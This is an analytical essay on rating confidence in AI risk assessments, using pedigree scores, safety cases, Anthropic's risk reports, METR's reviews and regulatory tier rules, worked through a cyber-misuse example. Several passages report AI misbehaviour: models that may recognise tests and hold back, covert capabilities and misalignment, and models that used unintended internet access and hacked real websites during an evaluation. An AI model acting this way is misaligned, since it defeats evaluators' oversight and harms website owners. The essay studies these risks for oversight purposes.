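In 1999 Hans de Kwaadsteniet, a statistician at the Dutch national institute for public health and the environment, publicly accused the institute of relying too much on models and too little on measurements, which gave Dutch environmental assessment a reason to adopt such methods. The guidance that followed, *RIVM/MNP Guidance for Uncertainty Assessment and Communication* (van der Sluijs, Risbey and colleagues, 2003), includes NUSAP among its tools. Its table for classifying uncertainties also has columns for the strength of the underlying knowledge and the influence of values on the analysts' choices. Staff begin with a short checklist and use the detailed guidance only if a problem seems to need it.

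PBL, the successor to the agency that published the guidance, later issued a second edition. PBL's *Guidance for Uncertainty Assessment and Communication* refers to "a decade of fruitful use". This is PBL's own assessment, and it is better evidence that staff found the method practical than that the method improved decisions.

### When scores become spread

Life-cycle assessment, which adds up a product's environmental effects from raw materials to disposal, has its own pedigree matrix. Weidema and Wesnæs (1996), in *Data quality management for life cycle inventories*, proposed five indicators: the data's reliability, their completeness, and how closely they match the time, place and technology being studied. They applied these indicators to data on the energy needed for a kilogram of rye bread.

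The ecoinvent database, which many life-cycle studies rely on, goes a step further and converts these scores into statistical spread. Each indicator gets a score from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and each score adds a fixed amount of variance:

total variance = basic variance + the sum of the amounts for the five scores

This is the variance of the logarithm of the quantity, so the result is a range of multiples, such as half to double. In version 3 of the database, the worst scores add 0.04 for reliability, 0.008 for completeness, 0.04 for time, 0.002 for place and 0.12 for technology. Together they add 0.21. Leaving out the basic variance, that gives a standard deviation of about 0.46 and a 95% range whose ends are

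estimate ÷ 2.5 and estimate × 2.5

since e^(1.96 × 0.46) is about 2.5.

The conversion is useful in practice because someone assessing a car may use thousands of inputs and cannot think hard about each one's scores. Giving a badly documented input a wider default range is better than treating it as exact, and a computer can then carry all the ranges through to the result. *Compilation of an economy-wide material flow database for 14 stock-building materials*, which covers 177 countries from 1900 to 2016, also uses pedigree scores to estimate how far reported figures might deviate.

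But the conversion defeats much of NUSAP's purpose, which was to keep reliability separate from spread. A reader who sees only the final range cannot tell whether it comes from careful measurements of something variable or from one old measurement of the wrong technology. The conversion also leaves the estimate in the middle of the range, so widening the range does not correct for a proxy that runs too high, as a test without defenders probably does.

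The amounts were expert judgements about industrial data, and they would also be far too small for AI. Suppose the multipliers for vetted customers in the cyber case got the worst score on all five indicators. The conversion would turn the estimate of $0.32 billion a year into a range of about $0.13 billion to $0.8 billion. Even with the worst possible scores, the whole range would be below the $1 billion benchmark, although the earlier example of weaker vetting put the estimate at $1.05 billion.

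Not all studies use the scores to calculate uncertainty. *Integrated environmental and nutritional efficiencies of local foods in Indonesia*, for example, averages them into a rating for each food and presents that rating as a qualitative appraisal.

EFSA's guidance, by Benford and colleagues, offers a compromise by suggesting that experts look at any NUSAP scores before they judge the overall uncertainty as a probability. Unlike a fixed conversion, this lets the experts decide that a poor proxy makes the estimate too high, or that a missing check hardly matters in this instance. Their judgement may still be wrong, but readers can see both the scores and how the experts interpreted them.

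### Averages, disagreement and time

Averaging the columns is the most doubtful step in NUSAP. The scores are ranks, so the usual objections to doing arithmetic with ranks apply, and a good average can hide a fatal flaw. For example, a developer might use a very thorough measurement of a model's skill at chess to estimate its skill at hacking. That estimate might score 0 for proxy and 4 in every other column, for a strength of 0.75. It would be worthless, yet it would have the same strength as a useful number that scored 3 in every column.

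Costanza and colleagues anticipate part of this, calling the grade "a simple and suggestive index, and not a measured quantity" and warning against putting it into elaborate mathematics. That is a fair defence if the grade is used to prompt questions, but a poor one if a regulator uses a cut-off such as 0.5 to decide which safeguards apply. Using the lowest column score as the grade would catch the chess example and match their weakest-link rule for products. But it would give nearly every AI estimate a 0 or a 1, much as Flage and Aven's rule would rate nearly all of them weak.

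The evidence on whether scorers agree is encouraging but limited. In *Multi-user test of the Data Quality Matrix for product life cycle inventory* (Weidema, 1998), seven people scored the same ten datasets. They gave the same score in most cases, and where they differed, they usually chose neighbouring scores. But the datasets described ordinary processes, and some of the indicators, such as the age of the data, are easy to check. People would probably agree less about whether a simulated network resembles a real bank.

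Scorers may also agree on the component scores but disagree on the overall grade. Benford and colleagues describe a trial of the IPCC's scheme in which six assessors rated an estimate of children's exposure to melamine in contaminated chocolate. All six gave the same ratings for evidence and agreement, but four rated confidence "medium to high" and two rated it "low to medium". This is a good reason to publish the separate pedigree scores along with the grade.

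Stein, Kearns and colleagues (2020) go further and treat disagreement as useful information. In *Cheat sheet for model uncertainty assessment*, a guide from the drug company Novartis, they recommend showing reviewers' scores side by side, and consider careful thought about the model more important than the exact scores. They also advise scoring a model while planning it, so that effort goes to the most critical parts, and again before anyone relies on it.

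Benford and colleagues estimate that a NUSAP assessment takes hours or days and that assessors need a training course. In their comparison of methods, they give NUSAP the lowest mark for the meaning of its output, because an ordinal score does not give a range of possible answers or their probabilities. They also find no theoretical basis for taking the median of several experts' scores.

The time needed depends on the number of inputs. The cyber model's tables contain about 75: five for each of ten kinds of attack, and a multiplier for each combination of five release types and five attacker levels. If six experts scored each input on four columns, they would give about 1,800 scores. A sensitivity analysis can shorten the list before scoring starts, since most of the inputs hardly affect the total.

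### Scoring the cyber case

Anterola and colleagues do not give their inputs pedigree scores. The scores here are illustrative, and another scorer could reasonably differ by a point on several of them. Each release multiplier is the share of harm from public access that remains when only vetted customers can use the model.

| Input | Proxy | Empirical basis | Method | Validation | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
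| Success rate against large companies, 60% | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Baseline harm, $500 billion a year | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.56 |
| Extra attempts because of AI, 2% to 20% | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Release multipliers, 0.1% to 9% | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.31 |

The success rate comes from direct measurements under controlled conditions, but only ten of them, so its empirical basis gets 3. AISI's method is about the best available in a young field, so method also gets 3. The proxy gets 1 because the simulation has no active defenders and starts with the attacker already inside the network. If the question were only how often Claude Mythos Preview completes this simulation, the proxy would get 4. The pedigree therefore depends on what the number is used for. Validation gets 1 because no other organisation has repeated the test, and the only other estimate of the rate, a rough 8.4%, differs from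 it by a factor of seven.

The baseline is a good measure of the harm, although it leaves out some costs. Its empirical basis scores 2 because two of its three sources are national surveys scaled up to the world. The method is acceptable, but the tenfold interval suggests it isn't settled. Validation scores 2 because the three sources and the earlier estimates provide some check on one another.

Anterola and colleagues chose the percentages for extra attempts, which makes them educated guesses with no visible method and no check. The release multipliers are guesses too, but they have some structure:

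multiplier = access × capability × volume × chance of avoiding detection + leakage

Access is the share of criminals who get past the vetting, capability is how much of the model's ability they can still use, volume is how fast they can work, and leakage covers routes such as theft of the model. These four parts would be a sensible way to organise an audit, but nobody has measured them, so the method scores only 1.

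Scorers using the matrix could disagree widely on the proxy scores for the last two inputs. Both guesses are about the right quantity, which suggests a high score, but neither is a measurement, which suggests a 0. A proxy score of 0 lowers the strength of the multipliers from 0.31 to 0.13.

Under the weakest-link rule, the estimate for public access takes the grade of the extra attempts. In NUSAP notation it becomes

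70 billion dollars a year, factor of 10 [0.25]

where "factor of 10" is the distance from the lowest to the highest value as the baseline varies. This is a more honest way to print "$67.90 billion".

For the diagnostic diagram, influence can be the percentage by which the result rises if an input is 10% higher. The result for vetted customers rises by 10% for the baseline, the extra attempts and the multipliers, because it is proportional to each of them. It rises by only about 5% for the success rate, which affects just the intrusions into large companies. The diagram then looks like this:

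| Vetted customers only | Strength below 0.5 | Strength of 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| **Influence of 10%** | Extra attempts; release multipliers | Baseline harm |
| **Influence of 5%** | None | Success rate |

The simulated attack gets most of the attention but is in the corner of the diagram that least needs work. The multipliers belong in the corner that most needs it, which is consistent with the earlier case for auditing vetting. The diagram also shows that the extra attempts need work. They are easy to overlook because no test measures them, but police and insurers might be able to measure them by tracking how attacks change after a model's release.

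For public access, the multiplier is 100% by definition, so only the number of extra attempts remains in the top-left corner of the diagram. That number would have to be about 68 times too high to bring the central estimate down to $1 billion. The diagram shows which inputs, if better known, would most improve the estimate, but improving them may not change the tier. A regulator assigning a tier could instead measure an input's influence by how large an error in it would move the system across the boundary.

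### Columns for AI

Stein and colleagues replaced the standard columns with nine questions about drug models, including separate ones on how well a model predicts within the range of its data and beyond it. An AI matrix needs columns of its own as well, because the standard ones do not ask how hard testers tried to bring out a model's abilities, or who they worked for. A possible version is:

| Score | Elicitation effort | Independence of the tester | Resemblance to real use |
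|---|---|---|---|
| **4** | Several skilled teams, with budgets raised until results level off | Several outside teams with full access and their own tests | Records of real use |
| **3** | One skilled team, with tools tuned to the model and a large budget | One outside team that chooses its own tests | Realistic trial with active defenders or real users |
| **2** | Standard tools and a large budget | Outside team whose tests or access the developer limits | Realistic setting with one or two obstacles missing |
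| **1** | Standard tools and a small budget | Separate team within the company | Simulation with several obstacles missing |
| **0** | Default settings, or effort not reported | The team that built the model, or tester not named | Written questions |

For test results, a column for resemblance to real use would replace the proxy column, because an unrealistic test would otherwise lose points in both. Mythos Preview's six successes in ten might get 2 for elicitation, 3 for independence and 1 for resemblance. The elicitation score would be 2 because results were still improving at the largest budget. A scorer should also record whether the model showed signs of recognising that it was being tested.

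Elicitation effort differs from the other two columns because its importance depends on the test result. A test shows only the least a model can do, so weak elicitation casts doubt on a model's failure at a task but not on its success. Averaging the three scores would mark down both results equally. A regulator should instead use a low elicitation score to question claims that a model is safe, and largely ignore it when the model has succeeded at the task.

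## Confidence in an AI safety argument

Pedigree scores apply to individual numbers, but some tiers depend on what engineers call a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. A safety case has one main claim, smaller claims that support it, and evidence for the smallest claims. For example, a developer might argue that a model is safe to release because it cannot break into a real company, and cite ten failed attacks on a simulated network as evidence. The developer also has to justify each link, such as why failure in a simulation implies failure in reality.

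Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, study a safety case whose main claim is "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Whoever decides on the release needs to know how far to trust that claim. Barrett and colleagues compare the claim to a forecast of sunshine from a forecaster who is right 95% of the time. The 95% measures the forecaster's reliability and is separate from the forecast.

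Confidence in a safety case likewise differs from the likelihood of harm. Suppose a developer argues that the yearly chance of a serious incident is at most 1%, and a reviewer is 80% confident that the argument is sound. This does not mean that there is a 20% chance of an incident, because a system can be safe even if the argument for its safety is bad. But if the chance of an incident would be 10% where the argument fails, the overall chance could be as high as

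0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%

Most of this comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

### A shutdown within seven days

The cyber-misuse case is an "inability" argument, meaning an argument that the model cannot cause the harm. Developers of more capable models may need a "control" argument, that safeguards would stop the model from causing harm, or a "trustworthiness" argument, that the model could cause harm but would not. The main claim in the cyber-misuse case rests on two others: that the model would not help attackers carry out conventional cyberattacks, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

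Barrett and colleagues expand part of the second claim into a hypothetical example, which they do not present as a strong argument. In the example, the developer claims it could detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days. It also claims that no new kind of attack has ever done more than $1 billion of damage in the seven days after its detection, and infers that an attack using AI would not either.

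Writing the argument out exposes its assumptions. The seven days cover several activities in sequence, so the claim fails if there is a delay between them. The evidence for the final shutdown is a successful test of the emergency procedure, but staff might not follow the procedure under real pressure. The inference from past attacks seems weaker still, because AI could help an attack spread faster than any on record.

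The example follows Assurance 2.0, a method from Bloomfield and Rushby. Assessors first build a safety case whose conclusion follows logically if the evidence is good enough. They then look for "defeaters", reasons part of the case might fail, and try to resolve them. Finally, they decide whether the remaining doubts are acceptable. Ideally, no credible doubt remains that could change the decision.

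A defeater can attack a claim, its evidence or the link between them. If a developer infers that a model cannot attack real companies because its simulated attacks failed, a critic could point to a real attack, show that the testers used too small a budget, or argue that the model recognised the test and held back. Barrett and colleagues want people inside and outside the company to have the explicit job of finding such flaws, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

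They also explain how to weigh evidence. A claim may have a high probability only because the assessor already believed it, so they look at how much the evidence changed the probability. A second piece of evidence multiplies confidence in a claim by

P(second evidence, if the claim is true) ÷ P(second evidence)

where both probabilities take the first piece of evidence as given. Suppose a first test leaves a reviewer 80% confident that a model cannot attack a defended network. Another team then runs a more realistic trial, which the model would fail 90% of the time if the claim is true and 30% of the time if it is false. If the model fails, confidence rises to 92%. Repeating the original test would do much less. If the model would fail the repeat 99% of the time when the claim is true and 95% of the time when it is false, another failure raises confidence only to 81%.

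### Five claims at 95%

In the cyber case, Claude Mythos Preview adds less than $1 billion of harm a year if only vetted customers can use it. That verdict seems to follow from five claims:

- Cybercrime without AI costs at most $1 trillion a year, divided among kinds of attack as the harm model assumes.
- Public access would not lead to more extra attacks than the harm model assumes.
- Those extra attacks would not succeed more often than it assumes.
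- Vetting and monitoring stop at least the assumed share of the harm.
- Theft and leaks of the model add no more harm than assumed.

Suppose a reviewer is 95% confident in each claim. If the claims are independent, the chance that all five are true is

0.95⁵ = 0.77

If the reviewer does not know how the claims are related, adding up the five doubts, as EFSA's experts did with food intake, still gives a lower limit:

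chance that all five are true ≥ 1 − (5 × 0.05) = 0.75

The figure could be as high as 95% if the claims are only ever false together, as they might be if they all relied on one test. But in that case, a reviewer who overlooked a fault in the test would have rated all five claims too high.

Nobody has measured how well the vetting works, so 95% is generous for the fourth claim. If confidence in that claim is 60%, confidence in the whole argument falls to 49% if the five claims are independent, and it cannot exceed 60% even if the other four are certain.

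The list also leaves out the harm model's assumption that the AI system would not help criminals who already attack large companies. Without that assumption, ransom attacks could add $20 billion of harm under public access. The 0.9% multiplier for vetted access would reduce that to $0.18 billion, or $0.36 billion at the highest baseline. The total at that baseline would rise from $0.63 billion to $0.99 billion, before counting the other nine kinds of attack.

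A sixth claim could cover this gap but not a flaw that nobody has noticed, and neither the 77% nor the 75% allows for such a flaw. If the reviewer put the chance of an unlisted flaw at 10%, the guaranteed figure would fall from 75% to 65%, though it is hard to see what evidence could support the 10%.

### Can anyone justify 99.3%?

Barrett and colleagues tried similar calculations on a fragment of the cyber-misuse case with seven parts. For 95% confidence in the fragment's conclusion, they needed 99.3% confidence in every part, whether they multiplied the probabilities or added up the doubts. They expect the same confidence to be harder to reach for a full safety case, because it has many more parts. Separate arguments for the same claim could help. If two independent arguments each have a 90% chance of being sound, the chance that both fail is 1%.

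To estimate the probabilities, Barrett and colleagues adapt the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, consider one another's reasoning and revise their answers. They use large language models instead of human experts so that other people can repeat the procedure and inspect the reasoning. This is useful, but the procedure can still give the same wrong answer every time. Models trained on similar data may also make the same mistakes, in which case their agreement is weak evidence.

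Many safety professionals distrust numerical methods for measuring confidence. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had negative views of these methods and only one had a positive view. They also cite Graydon and Holloway, who found that the methods sometimes give implausible results and that their proponents usually illustrate them with examples instead of testing them. Bloomfield and Rushby think their method avoids these problems because it applies numbers only to arguments that have already passed a logical check. Even so, they attach little significance to the absolute values and would use the numbers to compare arguments or find weak points.

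Barrett and colleagues seem right to conclude that putting numbers on confidence is difficult, but that the attempt improves the safety case. In the vetted-customer example, the exact figure of 49% matters much less than finding that one claim limits confidence in the whole argument. However, a regulator should not assign a tier by checking whether such a number exceeds 95%.

### Anthropic's eight claims

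Anthropic's August Risk Report contains something close to a safety case for misalignment. Its eight claims include all three types of argument. The first claim is about inability, and is that Anthropic's models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". Others are about trustworthiness, such as the claim that severe misalignment across a wide range of situations is "very unlikely" to exist without Anthropic knowing. In two claims about control, Anthropic rates how likely it is to prevent the harm if misalignment exists.

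Anthropic gives four reasons for the "very unlikely" rating, based on its earlier models, its experiments with deliberately adversarial training, its training of the current models and its tests of their alignment. It rates the conclusion from each reason only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several reasons can justify a stronger conclusion than any one of them, but only if they are unlikely to be wrong together. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which could weaken several of its claims at once.

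The eight claims also depend on one another. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic concedes that many of the other claims would fail if the first one were false. If "unlikely" means a 10% chance that the models have strong covert capabilities, nobody should be more than 90% confident in an argument that needs this claim.

The seventh claim is that Anthropic's analysis of threats is sufficient. The analysis covers eight ways a misaligned model might contribute to a catastrophe. Mowshowitz finds the list useful but disputes the claim, because a company's answers to threats it has prepared for show little about how it would handle one it has not prepared for. Anthropic has already missed a large problem. In one evaluation, its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review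 its past tests.

### "Low risk", with low confidence

METR's October review separates the likelihood of harm from confidence in the argument. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was low but found the report "far from adequate" to rule out misalignment. The IPCC might have written this as "low risk (low confidence)". The two judgements are compatible, as an engineer may expect a bridge to hold but think its inspection was poor. A tier based only on the best guess would have left out the criticism of the evidence.

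A tier would also have hidden METR's reason for agreeing. The reviewers relied mostly on the models' limited capabilities (the inability argument) and less on Anthropic's safeguards (control) or alignment training (trustworthiness). An inability argument gets weaker as models improve, so the same reviewers might reject a "low" rating for the next model even if its safeguards were identical.

They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This objection is serious because an assessment that would return "low" whether or not the risk is low adds almost no evidence. The two probabilities in the formula above would then be nearly equal.

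Withheld evidence also changed the reviewers' view. Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its report, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone scoring only the public version would probably have been too generous. But readers cannot correct for this by always marking a developer down, because withheld evidence can also be favorable. In 2025, OpenAI privately answered an "assurance checklist" for METR's evaluation of GPT-5, and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) records that the answers increased METR's confidence in the results.

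Anthropic had already accepted part of the criticism. It chose "low" over "very low" because of its own uncertainty, and listed ways its argument might fail. Its comments on METR's draft led to small changes in wording but did not alter the conclusions. A week after the review, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) included a broader defence of the company's record by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei was answering a different critic, and cited costly decisions such as strong safeguards against biological misuse. These are some evidence that Anthropic takes safety seriously, but they do not show that its methods would detect a misaligned model.

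Anthropic has stated risk and confidence separately before. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible". In the full report, Anthropic (2025) was "moderately confident" that Claude Opus 4 had no consistent, coherent dangerous goals. A tier label could briefly state both the level of risk and the confidence in that assessment.

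### When doubt reaches the threshold

In November, METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk from automated research, and this time doubts about the evidence directly affected a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had concluded in August that they had not, though with less confidence than before. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company was less confident partly because its best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too near the top for the tests to be informative.

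The two organisations could therefore agree about the risk and still put the same model on different sides of a threshold. A regulator would have learned more from the label "below the threshold, but plausibly above it" than from either verdict.

OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage of its lifecycle. In September, OpenAI wrote that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case.

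OpenAI describes a safety case as a "comprehensive, structured" and "evidence-based" argument. This definition covers the argument's form but doesn't specify how confident a reviewer must be in it. OpenAI acknowledges that AI developers will struggle to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Barrett and colleagues note that standards for car electronics and aircraft software define how much assurance work a given level of risk requires, but frontier AI has no equivalent, so each developer decides for itself when it has done enough.

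### Who should rate the confidence?

A developer knows the most about its own system and also has the most to gain from a good rating. Anthropic retroactively changed a rating from "very low" to "low" after it discovered the gap in its bioweapon filters, which shows that a developer can overrate its evidence without intending to mislead. It also shows that a developer can correct itself in public, although the original rating had stood for months.

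Publishing the reasoning lets outsiders challenge individual claims, as Mowshowitz did. This works less well when the best evidence is secret. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That may be a good reason, especially if faster progress elsewhere would be dangerous. But readers have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they cannot see. METR helps somewhat by describing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

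Scorers who work at the company but did not write the safety argument can see confidential evidence without the company having to publish it. Anthropic tried this in its 2025 pilot, when two people who had not written the main report wrote an internal review. Internal scorers may still share their colleagues' assumptions and interests. Companies could check whether separation helps by having authors and reviewers rate the same claims before discussing them, then comparing their ratings with an outside group's.

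Anthropic has also asked its own model, Claude, for a review. According to Mowshowitz, Claude's review in the August report raised the concern that Anthropic knows in advance what it will measure, and may therefore improve the measured results more than the model. This is a good objection, so AI reviewers can be useful critics, but Claude should not have the final say on whether it is misaligned.

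The best evidence for outside review is that it has changed developers' arguments. METR reviewed the February version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, then a revised version from March. It also published two versions of its review of the February assessment of automated research, and expected Anthropic to update the public report to match. In the updated review, METR still found the conclusion inadequately supported. These cases show that outsiders can find weaknesses and get a developer to respond, but not that the final ratings were accurate.

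Outside evaluators need internal access to assess a safety argument, and METR's access has improved. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news article, reports that in October Anthropic began giving six METR staff almost the same access as its own risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto the risk analysis they publish. The October review of misalignment predated these terms.

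Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges also cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR's willingness to criticise Anthropic in public is some evidence against this concern, though perhaps weaker than it seems, because criticism of a company's reasoning harms the company less than a finding that its model is too dangerous to use. A regulator could reduce the problem by choosing and paying the reviewers itself.

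People could misuse the ratings even with independent reviewers. A developer can cite low confidence in the evidence of danger as a reason to put off expensive safeguards, and an opponent can cite low confidence in the evidence of safety as a reason to delay a release indefinitely. Both may be describing the same evidence accurately. Either side could quote METR's finding, in the assessment of AI research at Anthropic, that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to put it together.

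A regulator could require anyone who cites low confidence to name the claim they doubt, the evidence that would change their mind, and how long that evidence would take to collect. For the vetted-customer release, a critic might doubt that vetting stops enough criminals and ask for a three-month audit. If the developer refuses the audit, or the critic keeps objecting after a good result without giving a new reason, the regulator has grounds to discount that party's claims. The rule would work poorly for doubts about unlisted flaws, since nobody can specify a test for a flaw they have not thought of. A critic with that kind of doubt should have to state it openly, so the regulator can decide how much caution it warrants.

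## Rules for assigning a tier when the evidence is weak

Weak evidence changes a system's tier only if the plausible range for an estimate crosses a boundary between tiers, or if the rules treat weak evidence as a reason to move the system to a different tier. Otherwise, a regulator can assign the tier without resolving the uncertainty.

For example, Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold for automated AI research that a company crosses if its models improve at least five times as fast as their earlier trend, measured over at least three months. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview 134 days after Claude Opus 4.5, and its score on an index of many benchmarks was 161, up from 145. That is 2.7 times the trend. Measuring from the more recent Claude Opus 4.6, which means ignoring the three-month minimum, gives 3.3 times. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to reach the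 threshold, so neither the choice of starting model nor the slight imprecision in the scores affects the result. If the threshold had been three times the trend, the choice of starting model would have decided the result.

Public access to Mythos Preview is just as easy to classify if the boundary is $1 billion of added harm a year, because the estimates run from $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion. But this check is only as reliable as the range, and a harm that nobody has listed could put the true figure outside it.

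Anthropic explained in May 2025 that under its policy, a model needed stronger protections if it had reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that it was "sufficiently far below" one. Under a rule like this, weak evidence could move system B up a tier even if its estimate stayed at 1%, and a month of good tests might move it back.

### Five decision rules

When a range does cross a boundary, a regulator needs a rule for choosing a side. Suppose the boundary is a limit on yearly harm. There are at least five candidates:

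- Central estimate: compare the limit with the best single estimate and ignore the range.
- Upper bound: compare the limit with a high percentile, such as the value that the true harm has only a 5% chance of exceeding.
- Worst case in a set: calculate expected harm under every probability distribution that the evidence allows, and compare the limit with the highest result.
- Weighted mix: compare the limit with α × highest expected harm + (1 − α) × lowest expected harm, where α is a number from 0 to 1 that rises with caution.
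- Robustness: list a wide range of scenarios, decide what result would be acceptable, and choose the option that achieves it in most of them.

The worst-case rule adapts maxmin expected utility, which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out in 1989. Under maxmin, the decision-maker picks the option whose lowest expected value across the set of distributions is highest. For system B, suppose again that release brings $2 million a year in benefits and that an incident would cost $50 million. If the probability of an incident is between 0.01% and 10%, release is worth between −$3 million and almost $2 million. Withholding the system is worth zero, so a decision-maker using maxmin would withhold it, even though release is worth $1.5 million at the estimated probability of 1%.

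The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed the weighted mix in 1951. For system B, it favours release if the weight on the worst case is below about 40%. Evidence cannot show what the weight should be, because the weight expresses how cautious to be.

This calculation depends entirely on the most pessimistic distribution in the set, and it sets the harm from withholding the system at zero. But if the system would have helped hospitals find flaws in their networks, withholding it also has a worst case, which a regulator who sorts systems only by their worst-case harm will overlook.

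One family of planning methods for deep uncertainty is based on robustness. Planners using these methods look for policies that do acceptably well in many possible futures and can be adjusted later. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* contrasts these newer methods with "predict-then-act" analysis, which starts from an agreed forecast and can encourage advisers to understate their uncertainty. The US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states used one of the robustness methods to find ways of making the Colorado River's water supply less vulnerable, and Costa Rica used it to evaluate its climate plan. The paper counts both as successes, but some of its authors work at RAND, which developed the method, and the examples are better evidence that governments can use it than that their decisions turned out well.

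### The rules in the cyber case

Vetting may leave more than the assumed 0.9% of the harm from gangs that break into large companies. This table adds two higher values, chosen here for illustration, and gives the total added harm per year from a release to vetted customers:

| Share of the gangs' harm that remains | $100 billion baseline | $500 billion baseline | $1 trillion baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
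| 0.9% | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
| 2.5% | $0.12 billion | $0.60 billion | $1.21 billion |
| 5% | $0.21 billion | $1.05 billion | $2.11 billion |

With a boundary at $1 billion a year, the five rules give:

| Rule | Public access | Vetted customers only |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | $67.9 billion: upper tier | $0.32 billion: lower tier |
| Upper bound, from the baseline's 90% interval | $135.8 billion: upper tier | $0.63 billion: lower tier |
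| Worst case in the set | $135.8 billion: upper tier | $2.11 billion: upper tier |
| Weighted mix | Upper tier at any weight | Upper tier if the weight on the worst case is above 46% |
| Robustness | Unacceptable at every baseline | Acceptable in six of nine scenarios |

All five rules put public access in the upper tier, so a regulator can decide that case without choosing between them. Their results differ for vetted customers, mostly because they use different ranges. The upper bound includes only uncertainty about the baseline, because nobody has a probability distribution for how well vetting works, while the worst case includes weak vetting. An analyst who assumed that 5% of the gangs' harm remained would also get an upper bound above $1 billion. A regulator should therefore specify both the rule and the uncertainties its range must include.

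All three failures involve weak vetting, which is more useful to know than the count of six acceptable scenarios out of nine. That count does not imply a 67% chance that the release is acceptable, because the scenarios are not equally likely and another row of weak vetting would change the count. If an audit found that less than 1.9% of the gangs' harm remained, the total would stay below $1 billion at every baseline in the table. A regulator could allow the release on that condition and restrict access if the audit found more.

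### Safety buffers

A safety buffer moves a system into a higher tier before its estimate reaches the boundary. If the true harm could be k times the estimate, a regulator can set

boundary with buffer = limit ÷ k

Dividing a $1 billion limit by a k of 2 puts the boundary at $500 million, so the vetted release, at $320 million, stays in the lower tier. With a k of 10, the boundary is $100 million and the release moves up a tier. The change happens at a k of about 3.2.

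Caputo and colleagues recommend sizing each buffer by the possible measurement error, so that a field with better measurements gets a smaller buffer. This gives developers a reason to improve their tests, whereas a fixed buffer would give every system the same margin regardless of how well it was measured. Caputo and colleagues would also require larger buffers in higher tiers, and stronger proof from anyone who wants to shrink one, because errors there do more damage.

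The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU Code requires safety margins to account for three possibilities. The risk may change after the assessment, for instance because the model improves. The assessment may be wrong, perhaps because testers did not draw out everything the model could do. People may also get around the safeguards or switch them off. Companies that sign the Code must describe their margins to the EU's AI Office, along with the foreseeable conditions under which their case for release would no longer hold. The Code does not specify how large the margins should be or give a formula for calculating them.

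Testers can measure some of these errors. On The Last Ones, the simulated network attack, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%. Suppose a developer tests only with the smaller budget but wants to act before a model can complete 22 of the 32 steps with the larger one. It should act when the model completes 14 steps with the smaller budget, because 14 × 1.59 is about 22.

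It is harder to size a buffer when the error is unknown. The Code suggests one approach by mentioning the historical accuracy of similar assessments. A regulator could record how far later testing exceeded each developer's result before release. If the next error is as likely as any earlier one to be the largest, then after n assessments

chance that the next error is larger than all n before it = 1 / (n + 1)

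A buffer as large as the worst of 19 past errors would be too small about 5% of the time, and one based on four past errors would be too small 20% of the time. These rates hold whatever the distribution of the errors, but they assume that the new model resembles the old ones, which is doubtful after a big jump in ability or once models learn to underperform in tests. The method also works only for quantities that somebody eventually measures, and nobody will ever observe exactly how much a model added to the harm from cybercrime worldwide.

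Without a record, a regulator can work out how large an error would change the tier and judge whether an error that large is plausible. For the vetted release, the error would have to be a factor of 3.2. The baseline alone could be twice the central estimate, so a further error of only about a factor of 1.6 in everything else, including the unmeasured effect of vetting, would change the tier. This thin margin is a good reason to insist on the audit.

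A regulator can also build the buffer into the threshold's definition. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends acting when a model causes a "substantial" increase in risk, without waiting for a "severe" one. For models with downloadable weights, it suggests a threshold about halfway to the ability of a human expert. It also recommends ignoring a model's guardrails when applying some thresholds, because users can bypass or remove almost all of them. The halfway point is not based on any measurement, and half an expert's ability would be difficult to measure. But the lower threshold accounts for the fact that a developer cannot correct a mistake after releasing the weights.

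### The mean or the upper end

Raman and colleagues give developers a choice when measuring uplift, meaning how much an AI system improves people's performance at a dangerous task. Developers can check that the mean uplift is below the threshold, or that the upper end of its confidence interval is.

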